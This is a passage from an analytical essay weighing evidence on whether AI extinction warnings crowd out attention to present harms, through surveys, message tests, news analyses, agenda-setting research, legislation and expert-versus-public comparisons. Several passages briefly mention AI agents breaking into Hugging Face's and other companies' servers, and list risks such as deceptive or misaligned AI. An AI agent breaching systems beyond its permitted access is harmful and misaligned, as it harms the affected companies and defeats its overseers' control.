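Study 3 was larger and found neither change. Its estimate for impact was +0.11, with a P value of 0.45. That P value implies that the estimate is about 0.755 standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical amount an estimate varies from one sample to another. Dividing 0.11 by 0.755 gives a standard error of about 0.146. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −0.18 to +0.40.

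The true effect in Study 3 is therefore unlikely to have been a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but a fall of 0.1 or 0.15 remains possible. The lower limit is equivalent to 18 people in every 100 lowering their rating by one point out of ten and nobody else changing theirs. The same calculation for likelihood gives an interval from about −0.2 to +0.3. These results rule out a large distraction effect from a few headlines, but not a small one.

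The two impact estimates are 0.53 points apart, more than chance would often produce if both studies had measured the same thing. But the studies differed slightly. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and its participants rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. Either difference might have contributed to the gap. The safest reading is that the distraction effect on individuals is small or absent, since the one study that suggests otherwise was not confirmed by a better one.

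Hoes qualified the paper's conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her wording is closer to the evidence than the unqualified claim in the paper's title that existential risk narratives do not distract.

### A few minutes of reading in 2024

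Each participant saw five headlines once, and someone who reads about extinction every week for two years might react differently. The control group had also lived through the pause letter, the Statement on AI Risk and the Bletchley summit. Many of its members had presumably heard that AI might destroy humanity, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who already knew about the debate. If the publicity of 2023 had distracted everyone equally from present harms, the comparison between groups would not show it.

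Prolific's participants sign up to answer surveys, often on a computer, and may know more about technology than most people. All the fieldwork took place about two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so a headline about AI escaping human control might now hold readers' attention more, or they might see it as another present harm.

The climate research suggests a further problem with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which asked people directly about immediate risks and so reminded them of those risks. If warnings of catastrophe make people forget about biased software, asking them about it is a poor way to detect the effect. A better test might ask people, a week after they read the headlines, to say in their own words what worries them about AI, or let them choose which of several articles to read next. The three experiments also measured willingness to sign a petition and support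 for AI policies in some rounds. These measures come closer to behaviour, but the published article concentrates on the three ratings.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, similarly treats the findings as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but not against one on institutions. It also suggests that describing AI as if it were human could make a speculative danger easier to picture, though it says researchers still need to test this.

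### The reverse test

The same experiments could also test whether news about immediate risks, such as bias and job loss, makes people less concerned about catastrophe, because one group read only about immediate risks. If it does, this group should have rated existential risks lower than the control group did.

The text of the article doesn't report whether warnings about present harms reduced worry about existential risks. A chart shows how each group in Study 3 rated existential risks, but Hoes and Gilardi don't estimate the difference or draw a conclusion about it. Their data and code are in a public archive, so other researchers could make the comparison. The article establishes only that warnings about existential risks don't reduce worry about present harms, though it is often summarised as proof that the two kinds of worry don't compete.

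Warnings about present harms could easily have a different effect on worry about long-term dangers than the reverse. A warning about superintelligence describes AI as extremely powerful, which gives readers who believe it no reason to think AI is harmless today. A story about hiring software that rejects good candidates describes AI as crude and unreliable. Some readers might conclude that such a technology will never threaten humanity, so the story would reduce their worry about long-term dangers. Others might conclude that companies can't be trusted to control anything they build, which would increase it. Both reactions are plausible, and there is no good way to tell which is more common without data.

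### Which warnings people find persuasive

Campaigners care more about which warning will get people to act than about whether one worry displaces another. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

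They used maximum difference scaling, in which respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each of the 18 messages a little over three times on average. The method stops people from calling everything very important, as they can on an ordinary rating scale.

Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower the result for the whole theme. This happened with mental health, where a speaker in one message said that AI had been a good therapist until it made him doubt what was real. People picked the other two mental health messages as best and worst almost equally often.

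Existential risk ranked last or second-last of the six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The description in the paper's abstract of existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics" therefore overstates the results.

Like the polls that made people pick a single answer, the ranking can't show how strong any message is, because one of the 18 would come first even if none persuaded anybody. Respondents had to prefer some messages to others, so the test also doesn't show that hearing about jobs makes people care less about extinction. And people who call a message compelling may never sign anything. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of them as a political matter, and many assumed that retraining was their own responsibility.

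Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in this question. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others for Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They write that society needs to mobilise at least some of the public to demand rules on AI, and they ask how to do it. They believe extinction is a real possibility. They want campaigns to start with jobs and children because they hope the resulting laws, such as compulsory safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, will also help prevent a catastrophe. Their test supports the strategy they favour, so it would be good for someone without a stake to repeat it.

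Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why existential risk fared poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they remember information better when it relates to their own lives. The researchers argue that a phrase like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may grab people's attention and then provoke them to dismiss it. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for AI.

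Nuclear war doesn't fit these explanations well, because it also threatens everyone with death, yet the 1983 film *The Day After* helped turn the public against it. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If so, the breaches of 2026 could have made loss of control easier to imagine and warnings about it more effective. The message test took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its ranking may be out of date.

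Search data gives some independent support to the idea that concrete harms do more to interest people in regulation. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the Statement on AI Risk and the Bletchley summit. They rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old in California, Adam Raine, had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose that month, though the researchers attribute this to the coverage of suicide. People search for many reasons, and a spike in one month is weak evidence of lasting interest. Still, a present harm appears to have drawn a little attention to the long-term danger as well.

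It is much less certain that this attention will lead to the laws these campaigners want. The summary of the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* concludes that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". The paper itself is more cautious, acknowledging that campaigns about present harms might end in content warnings or age limits for chatbots, which could satisfy the public without giving any regulator the power to inspect an advanced model. A law on present harms would then crowd out action on long-term dangers by seeming to solve the problem.

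### An evening at Harvard

Yudkowsky and Soares would give campaigners the opposite advice, to talk openly about extinction. In March 2026 Soares spoke about their book at Harvard University, and the audience answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Soares co-wrote the study with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who chaired the discussion and put common objections to him.

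The talk lasted about 13 minutes, the discussion 35 and the audience's questions another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The rise was smaller than those figures suggest. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent or 60–80 per cent, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

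The 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before raised their estimates the most, by an average of 12 points. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among 31 people with moderate knowledge, the average rose by 10 points. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, such as the point that models trained on human writing might understand human values fairly well. Two people are far too few to support any conclusion about experts.

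This audience was very unlike the public. They had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in its title, and before it began, 93 per cent of them agreed with the Statement on AI Risk, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's median estimate was 50 per cent, ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though the researchers weren't asked to assume unimpeded development.

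The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk or none. Although the answers were anonymous, some people may have raised their estimates because the speaker plainly wanted them to. Another 40 people answered the first survey but can't be matched to an answer to the second. If many of them left early because they weren't convinced, the audience would look more persuadable than it was. Nobody followed up weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

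Written arguments had less effect on specialists in another study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read short texts about AI safety. They generally liked the texts, and liked an excerpt by Stuart Russell about alignment the most. Afterwards they were slightly more inclined to say researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. People who have thought hard about a subject may have less reason to change their minds after one more article.

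The results of the message test and the Harvard survey can both be right. People in the message test had a few seconds to compare a sentence about extinction with a sentence about jobs, whereas the Harvard audience was already interested, heard the argument for an hour and could ask questions. An argument with several steps may do badly in a short message and well in a long talk, though the talk reaches far fewer people. Kestin and Soares didn't ask the audience about jobs, bias or children, so their survey can't show whether the newcomers who left more afraid of extinction had become less concerned about those issues.

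## Whether risks compete for attention in the news, in law and in funding

Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms, and Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate about AI shouldn't be "either-or". A reader can worry about both, but an editor with one space left on the front page has to choose, as does a legislature in the last week of its session or a foundation that has already promised most of its money for the year.

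### Agenda-setting and the limits of attention

Agenda-setting is the process by which news coverage affects which issues people and governments treat as important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw made the idea famous in 1972, when they compared how prominently the media covered five campaign issues with how important the audience thought each was. According to the Encyclopedia of Communication Theory (2009), people who see an issue covered repeatedly and with great emphasis come to accept it as legitimate and add it to their own concerns.

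Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that this process is zero-sum, so one issue can rise only if another falls. An American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually had room for seven or eight. Even when researchers let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five. Cable channels were already adding hours of news, but Zhu saw little evidence that they covered more issues, and he doubted that audiences could take in more. His argument might also apply to news websites, since readers have limited time even when space is unlimited.

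Zhu tested his theory on three subjects that worried Americans between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession. He counted stories in the *New York Times* and on three evening newscasts, then checked whether news about one subject changed how many people named another as the country's most important problem. The deficit and the war competed for attention. Deficit news drew people away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990, and war news drew people away from the deficit when Iraq invaded Kuwait and again when American-led forces gathered in the Gulf. But news about either subject made people more concerned about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters often speculating about what the deficit or the war would do to the economy.

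He counted four of the six relationships he tested as competitive, although two of those four weren't statistically significant. He also had only 16 polls to cover 48 weeks and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between the poll results. The test is decent evidence that issues can compete, but not that they nearly always do.

AI risks may be more like the war and the recession than like the war and the deficit. A reporter writing about an escaped AI agent has an obvious reason to mention what the same company's products are doing to jobs or privacy. Zhu cites a study of news about three related subjects, AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, which found that their coverage was either independent or mutually reinforcing.

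Competition does seem to be normal across the public agenda as a whole. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, studied American opinion from 1958 to 2020 using Gallup polls about the country's most important problem. Peng (2023) describes the result as an "essentially competitive" system whose balance has not changed over time. But this result is partly due to the poll question, because someone who names inflation as the most important problem has probably not named crime, however much crime worries them. Polls about national problems also can't show how concerns about bias and extinction compete within the subject of AI.

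The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described public attention as a scarce resource in 1988, but they also explained that a subject can gain more of it when discussion in one place prompts discussion in another. For example, a Senate hearing gives newspapers something to report, and the reports give senators a reason to hold another hearing. If that happens with AI, the subject as a whole could take attention from others, such as taxes or immigration, and every AI risk might get more coverage.

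Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, noticed that theories of competition have trouble explaining issues that stay in the news for years. One explanation, from Hilgartner and Bosk's model, is that people keep redefining a problem to keep it dramatic. The perceived problem with AI has moved from biased court software to chatbots that invent facts to agents that break into other companies' servers. Each new definition may displace the last one in the news while keeping AI there, so risks could compete for attention in any one month and still help each other get it over a decade.

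### What AI news has covered

In 2018, nearly 60 per cent of British news articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement, according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Industry also supplied a third of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did. By early 2023 the tone had changed. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes an analysis of British headlines that found frequent warnings of "impending dangers", while only 13 per cent concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses. Those dangers could be anything from pupils cheating on essays to human extinction, so the headlines show more alarm about AI but not whether it concerned present harms or long-term dangers.

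Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the kinds of risk separately. They collected English-language news articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and obtained the full text of 42,853 of them, from 27 countries in six regions. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify articles describing negative effects of AI and to summarise each effect, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

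Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries into categories by hand and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4o then sorted the rest. It was less reliable, and when the researchers checked it against the summaries they had sorted themselves, it had put 14.6 per cent into a wrong and irrelevant category. They therefore reported only six of their 12 broad categories, the ones in which the model had found at least 70 per cent of the cases they had found. These are the shares for five of the six:

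| Risk | All six regions | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal, such as job loss and political deception | 50.6% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% | 32.9% | 34.3% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% | 6.7% | 9.0% |

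Environmental risks came last, at 1.9 per cent worldwide. Societal risks ranked first and legal risks second in every region.

Kayser-Bril wrote in April 2026 that the AI industry "floods the zone with potential future risks". If it was doing so before late 2024, most of the news that Allaham and colleagues studied did not reflect it. But comparing 50.9 per cent for societal risks with 6.7 per cent for existential risk exaggerates the difference, because the societal category includes everything from election misinformation and lost jobs to unstable financial markets and damage to journalism. Discrimination alone appeared in 13.0 per cent of articles worldwide, less than twice the share for existential risk. Existential risk also got almost four times as much coverage as the environment, which campaigners against data centres could fairly complain about.

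The categories also overlap because one article can describe several risks, so the worldwide shares add up to about 115 per cent when environmental risks are included. A report on a congressional hearing, for example, might count under job loss, discrimination and extinction. If many of the articles that mention extinction also mention jobs, those two subjects are being covered together rather than competing for space. Allaham and colleagues don't report how often articles mentioned both.

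The share of articles also doesn't measure prominence, because a front-page investigation into loss of control counts the same as a joke about killer robots at the end of a phone review. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading roughly three-quarters of the articles they had selected, so the results leave out much of what subscribers to large newspapers saw.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent against 6.8 per cent). Yet the ABC poll of October 2026 found that Democrats worried about extinction more than Republicans did, the reverse of what we might expect if news coverage alone determined what people worry about. The comparison is loose, since the articles came from many countries and the last of them appeared two years before the poll.

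Another study by the same team shows that the measured share of news about long-term risk depends heavily on the categories used. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) sorted 12,385 articles from six countries using the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. The articles came from the same news database and the same 34 months. In this study, 20.0 per cent of American articles fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", three times the North American share for existential risk in the other study. That category includes both chatbots whose safeguards users can easily break and machines that wipe out humanity. Someone could therefore cite one study to argue that long-term risk dominates the news and the other to argue that it barely appears.

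Allaham and colleagues also compared the news with the academic papers behind the MIT repository. Misuse of AI by malicious people ranked third of seven categories in the papers, appearing in 71 per cent of them, and second in the news. Misinformation ranked last in the papers, at 46 per cent, and higher in the news. The researchers conclude that journalists give more weight than academics to tangible effects on society. The ranks are a fairer comparison than the percentages because each paper lists the risks of AI, while most news stories have one subject. But papers that list risks are a small part of AI research, so the comparison doesn't show how researchers divide their time.

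### Erich Grunewald's test of the distraction hypothesis

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance, complained that people on both sides were making confident claims about whether existential risk distracts from present harms without looking for evidence. He examined policy, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. He found some reason to think that attention to existential risk had not yet reduced attention to present harms, though he considered each piece of evidence weak on its own. He disclosed that his work was closer to the existential-risk side.

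For policy, Grunewald relied mainly on President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, which he would have expected it to neglect if extinction had displaced other concerns. He counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence for the other side, because three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk. The order is an imperfect indicator because nobody knows what it would have contained without the warnings of that spring. It might have gone further on discrimination. President Trump has since rescinded the order, which Allaham and colleagues mention as a sign of how political the subject has become. That ended both its protections against present harms and its checks on the most advanced models, so neither gained at the other's expense.

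The analysis of search data came closest to a statistical test. Grunewald estimated how search interest in 14 people, organisations and subjects changed when interest in existential risk rose, after allowing for general interest in AI. For ten of the 14, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose, while searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics" fell slightly.

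Grunewald treats copyright as the only possible exception to his conclusion, but by his own figures "AI ethics" is another. The pattern might mean that the argument over extinction made its critics better known and drew some interest away from the subjects they wanted to discuss. It might also mean very little, because most searches for "copyright" have nothing to do with AI, and the model is reliable only if no unmeasured event affected two kinds of search at once. A single television interview with Bender about extinction could be such an event.

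Trippenbach and colleagues reported that searches for both AI regulation and AI extinction rose after Adam Raine's death, which is weak evidence that attention to different AI risks grows together. Nobody seems to have rerun Grunewald's model on the years since 2023.

On Twitter, critics who focused on present harms gained followers at least as fast during the warnings of 2023 as before them. But follower counts reflect interest in a person, not necessarily in the harms they usually discuss, and a critic can gain followers by arguing about extinction instead of housing discrimination. The counts are also hard to update because many academics have left the site for rival networks.

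The grants are easier to interpret. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

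Grunewald's list of grants covers only three organisations and two funders, and some of the decisions may have predated the warnings. But funding has kept growing. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including several of the same funders, announced Humanity AI, a programme that promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on jobs, democracy, education and culture. Extinction warnings didn't stop this kind of funding. They may have slowed its growth, or sped it up by making AI seem important, but we can't tell which from the totals.

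Grunewald found the comparison with environmentalism the least helpful. People who defend warnings of extinction often point out that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting the public from dying birds. He suspected that nobody makes this accusation because few environmentalists care only about present damage. He also thought it reasonable to ask whether climate change had taken attention from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide.

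Grunewald eventually decided that the question of distraction was unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would stop arguing about it. They might argue less bitterly, but two foundation directors who both put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent would still want to know whether a campaign about that risk would reduce support for their projects against discrimination.

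### Laws and official programmes since 2025

Britain provides the best case for the distraction hypothesis. When the government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute, which had a limited staff, dropped its work on a present harm and kept its work on potential catastrophes, as people who complained of a "visibility gap" had feared.

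Even after the change, the institute kept working on fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are present harms. Other British regulators still deal with discrimination. Ministers explained the change in terms of national security and economic growth, so warnings of extinction may have had little to do with it.

The same pattern appeared in Washington, with an even clearer political cause. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's AI risk framework, and for testing advanced models for national security risks. The administration opposed diversity programmes everywhere, including in areas unrelated to superintelligence. In May 2025 Trump also signed the Take It Down Act, which addressed a present harm that both parties cared about by making it a crime to publish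 intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

California doesn't fit the distraction hypothesis, because its legislature passed bills on both catastrophic risks and present harms in the same session. Governor Newsom, who had vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, signed a milder one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026.

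Newsom also vetoed SB 7 that autumn, a bill that would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. He objected that it was too broad, much as he had objected that the 2024 catastrophe bill would burden companies. The cost to business explains both vetoes better than competition between risks does. Someone could still cite the fact that the later catastrophe bill became law and SB 7 didn't as evidence that long-term dangers distract from present harms.

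International summits moved in the opposite direction from the British institute. The Bletchley summit had focused on the most capable models. The next large summit of heads of government, in Paris in February 2025, focused on public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Britain declined to sign the final statement, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. India organised its February 2026 summit around "people, planet and progress". At first glance, this is crowding-out in reverse, with jobs and the environment replacing catastrophe on the agenda.

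France used its AI summit to announce about €109 billion of investment in AI, and India wanted to show what the technology could do for poorer countries. The promise of growth seems to have displaced catastrophic risk from much of the agenda, and people worried about biased software had little success there either. Campaigners who blame each other for lost attention may both be losing more of it to the promise of growth.

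### Telling competition from joint growth

Monthly counts of news stories about each risk, before and after a major warning, would be the best evidence of whether risks compete for press coverage. The counts would have to include the number of stories about each risk as well as its share of coverage, and the trend before the warning matters as much as the change after it. The economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that public interest in a problem tends to rise quickly and then fade as people get bored, whether or not the problem has improved. Coverage of one risk can therefore fall after a warning about another only because interest in the first was already fading.

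Suppose newspapers print 130 stories about biased software in February, 120 in March, 110 in April and 100 in May. At the end of May, scientists warn of extinction. In June, stories about extinction rise from 40 to 140, and stories about bias fall to 90. Coverage of bias was already falling by 10 stories a month, so there is no sign that the warning reduced it. If there had been 100 stories about bias in each of the earlier months, the fall to 90 would look more like displacement. Even then, at most 10 of the 100 extra stories about extinction would have replaced stories about bias. The rest would have taken space from something else or added to the total.

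Researchers could strengthen the test by comparing newspapers that covered the warning heavily with newspapers that nearly ignored it. If the number of stories about bias fell only in the first group, displacement would be the most likely explanation. They could also record where each story appeared, how long it was, and whether it mentioned both kinds of risk.

Much of the material for these tests already exists. Allaham and colleagues collected articles from January 2022 to October 2024, which covers 17 months on each side of the Statement on AI Risk, published on 30 May 2023. Sorting those articles by month would give the first decent test of the distraction hypothesis in the news. To test for reverse crowding-out, researchers could count stories about catastrophe before and after the reports of Adam Raine's death. The Hugging Face breach would be a poor choice for either test because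 it was both a present harm and a warning about later ones.

There are too few laws and grants for monthly counts to mean much, so studying them requires a different kind of record. For a legislature, it would help to know which bills committees dropped for lack of time and what they discussed instead. For a foundation, it would help to know which applications it rejected. If it rejected a project on discrimination and funded one on loss of control in the same round, and both would have drawn on the same fixed AI budget, then the two risks competed. Foundations seldom publish their rejections, though they do publish the grants they make.

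## How far public questions match those experts ask about the long term

A foundation that decided to spend more on long-term dangers would still have to choose which ones. It could ask experts or the public what worries them, but the two lists would only partly overlap. To judge either list, it would need some idea of what makes a long-term question worth asking.

### Four tests for a long-term question

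The most important considerations are how severe the outcome would be, whether people could reverse it, whether today's decisions affect it, and whether anyone is already working on it. Likelihood also matters, as in Sætra and Danaher's risk matrix.

These tests can rank the same dangers differently. Suppose AI trading programs could cause a financial crash that costs $5 trillion, while a government could use AI to watch its citizens so closely that nobody could remove it from power. The crash might do more damage in its first year. But economies usually recover from crashes, and the government might last for centuries, so the reversibility test would rank the government as the greater danger.

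The order can change again when we consider how few people work on each problem. Suppose 500 researchers are studying how to stop terrorists from using AI to design viruses, and five are studying whether children who rely on chatbots become worse at reasoning. One more researcher would add 0.2 per cent to the first group and 20 per cent to the second. Even if the viruses are the greater danger, that researcher might do more good by joining the smaller group.

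Extinction ranks first on severity and reversibility almost by definition, but its rank on the other two tests is debatable. If the danger comes from a kind of system nobody has designed yet, people today may be able to do little about it. If it comes from systems much like current ones, the safeguards that governments and companies choose now could matter a great deal.

### What worries 272 experts

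*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Researchers recruited them through direct invitations, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Between rounds, they saw the panel's ratings and anonymous explanations. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

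The study covered 24 risks, but the experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who gave 15 points to "catastrophic" was estimating a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2030. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy, so a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction.

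The experts made each estimate twice, first assuming that companies and governments took no extra precautions and then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones. Without extra precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent average chance of causing a catastrophe. These five were among the highest:

| Risk | No extra precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
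| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| A race that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

Here too, the ranking of risks depends on the measure. Power centralisation looks slightly more dangerous than a race between developers, but the experts expected precautions to reduce the risk from the race more. A government that wanted to achieve the most might start with the race. But the gap is only about three percentage points and may be due to chance. The researchers also didn't ask directly how easy each risk would be to reduce, and they described the precautions so briefly that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

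Each expert also picked the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8 per cent of the panel, followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). The top figure is about twice the 12.5 per cent each risk would have got if the experts had picked at random, but nearly three-quarters of the panel left that risk out, so the experts had no single shared priority.

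The question covered only harm between 2025 and 2030, so an expert whose greatest fear was extinction in 2045 could still have chosen disinformation. The list therefore shows what experts consider urgent, which may differ from what they consider most important for the long term.

The probabilities may also be too high. The researchers point out that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, although at least one tournament counted only disasters on the scale of 800 million deaths.

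### Experts and the public compared

People who build AI, as distinct from those who specialise in its risks, seem to worry less than the public does. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compares 400 registered American voters with 120 people who had written papers for three leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers had emailed 8,000 such people. Both groups rated the likelihood and impact of 18 possible harms, from discrimination to the collapse of civilisation.

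Voters and experts ranked the dangers similarly. Both thought existential catastrophes were less likely than economic or privacy harms, but much more damaging if they happened. Voters gave higher ratings overall for both likelihood and impact, including for the likelihood of existential catastrophes. They were also more in favor of slowing AI down.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell which group is wrong. Experts may play down dangers their own work helps create, while voters may worry too much about vivid subjects such as terrorism. Only 1.5 per cent of the experts contacted took part, so those who did may not be typical.

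The researchers also conclude that their findings effectively nullify the debate between near-term and long-term risk, because both groups took many kinds of danger seriously. This conclusion goes too far, since people can take both kinds of risk seriously and still disagree about how to divide a budget between them.

They also found that voters who thought misuse of AI was likely tended to expect political and economic harm, and that voters who expected those harms tended to expect a catastrophe. Experts treated these dangers as more independent of one another. The voters' answers resemble Kasirzadeh's idea that smaller harms can accumulate into an existential one, although some voters may have given high ratings to everything.

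A German study found a similar gap. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 15 statements each from a set of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs". On a scale from −100 to +100, the public's average rating was +35 for risk and −5 for usefulness, compared with +19 and +15 among the experts. Risk also had more influence on the public's overall opinion, in which perceived benefits counted for about twice as much as perceived risks, compared with about three times as much among experts.

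The two groups mostly agreed about which developments were likely within ten years, with some exceptions. The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity, escape human control or make people lonely. Experts thought it more likely that AI would improve people's health, but also that it would favour certain groups of people.

In 2023, critics described almost the opposite pattern, in which the people who build AI worry about extinction while everyone else worries about discrimination. However, only about 25 experts rated each statement in the study by Brauner and colleagues. Most of the experts were academics in Germany, and the heads of American AI companies may see things differently.

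*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) also reports a wide gap, though on other subjects. It draws on a 2025 survey of 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public. Among the researchers and developers, 31 per cent thought companies should be able to train AI on copyrighted material without consent, compared with 4 per cent of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest that a conflict of interest may partly explain this, since people who work on AI could earn more or advance faster if data were easier to get. They recruited through university email lists, social media and Reddit, so neither group represents a whole population, but a 27-point difference is hard to explain by sampling alone.

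Whether the public worries more than experts depends on which experts are asked. Researchers who publish technical papers tend to be less worried than voters, while the specialists in the Delphi study gave very high estimates for many risks.

### Questions that neither jobs nor extinction covers

Arguments about present harms and extinction can leave out slow, lasting changes that humanity would survive. *A survey of the potential long-term impacts of AI* discusses five areas where AI could have lasting effects: scientific progress, conflict and cooperation, power and inequality, how societies form beliefs and solve problems, and the values that guide humanity's future. AI could make each of these better or worse without escaping human control.

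Concentrated power is the clearest example. Governments and companies currently need large numbers of people to work, buy things and consent to their decisions, which gives those people some influence. The Delphi researchers cite an argument that AI could weaken this influence by replacing the people. For example, a city has to negotiate with striking bus drivers because the buses stop without them, but it would not have to if the buses drove themselves.

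Public worry about job losses is related to the question of concentrated power but doesn't fully address it. Benefits could replace a bus driver's wages, but not the power to stop the buses by striking. Losing that power might be harder to reverse than losing income, because the people who wanted to reverse it would have less power to do so. Today's decisions about competition law and who owns AI systems could affect that loss of power, so concentrated power does well on at least three of the four tests.

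Another slow danger is the loss of a shared sense of reality, which 21.6 per cent of the experts in the Delphi study put among their top three concerns. The public worries about misinformation too, but worrying about whether one video is genuine is different from worrying about what happens when nobody trusts any video. If nobody did, a politician filmed taking a bribe could call the recording a fake, and voters would have no good way to find out. Better labelling might solve the problem of identifying individual fakes, but trust could take much longer to rebuild.

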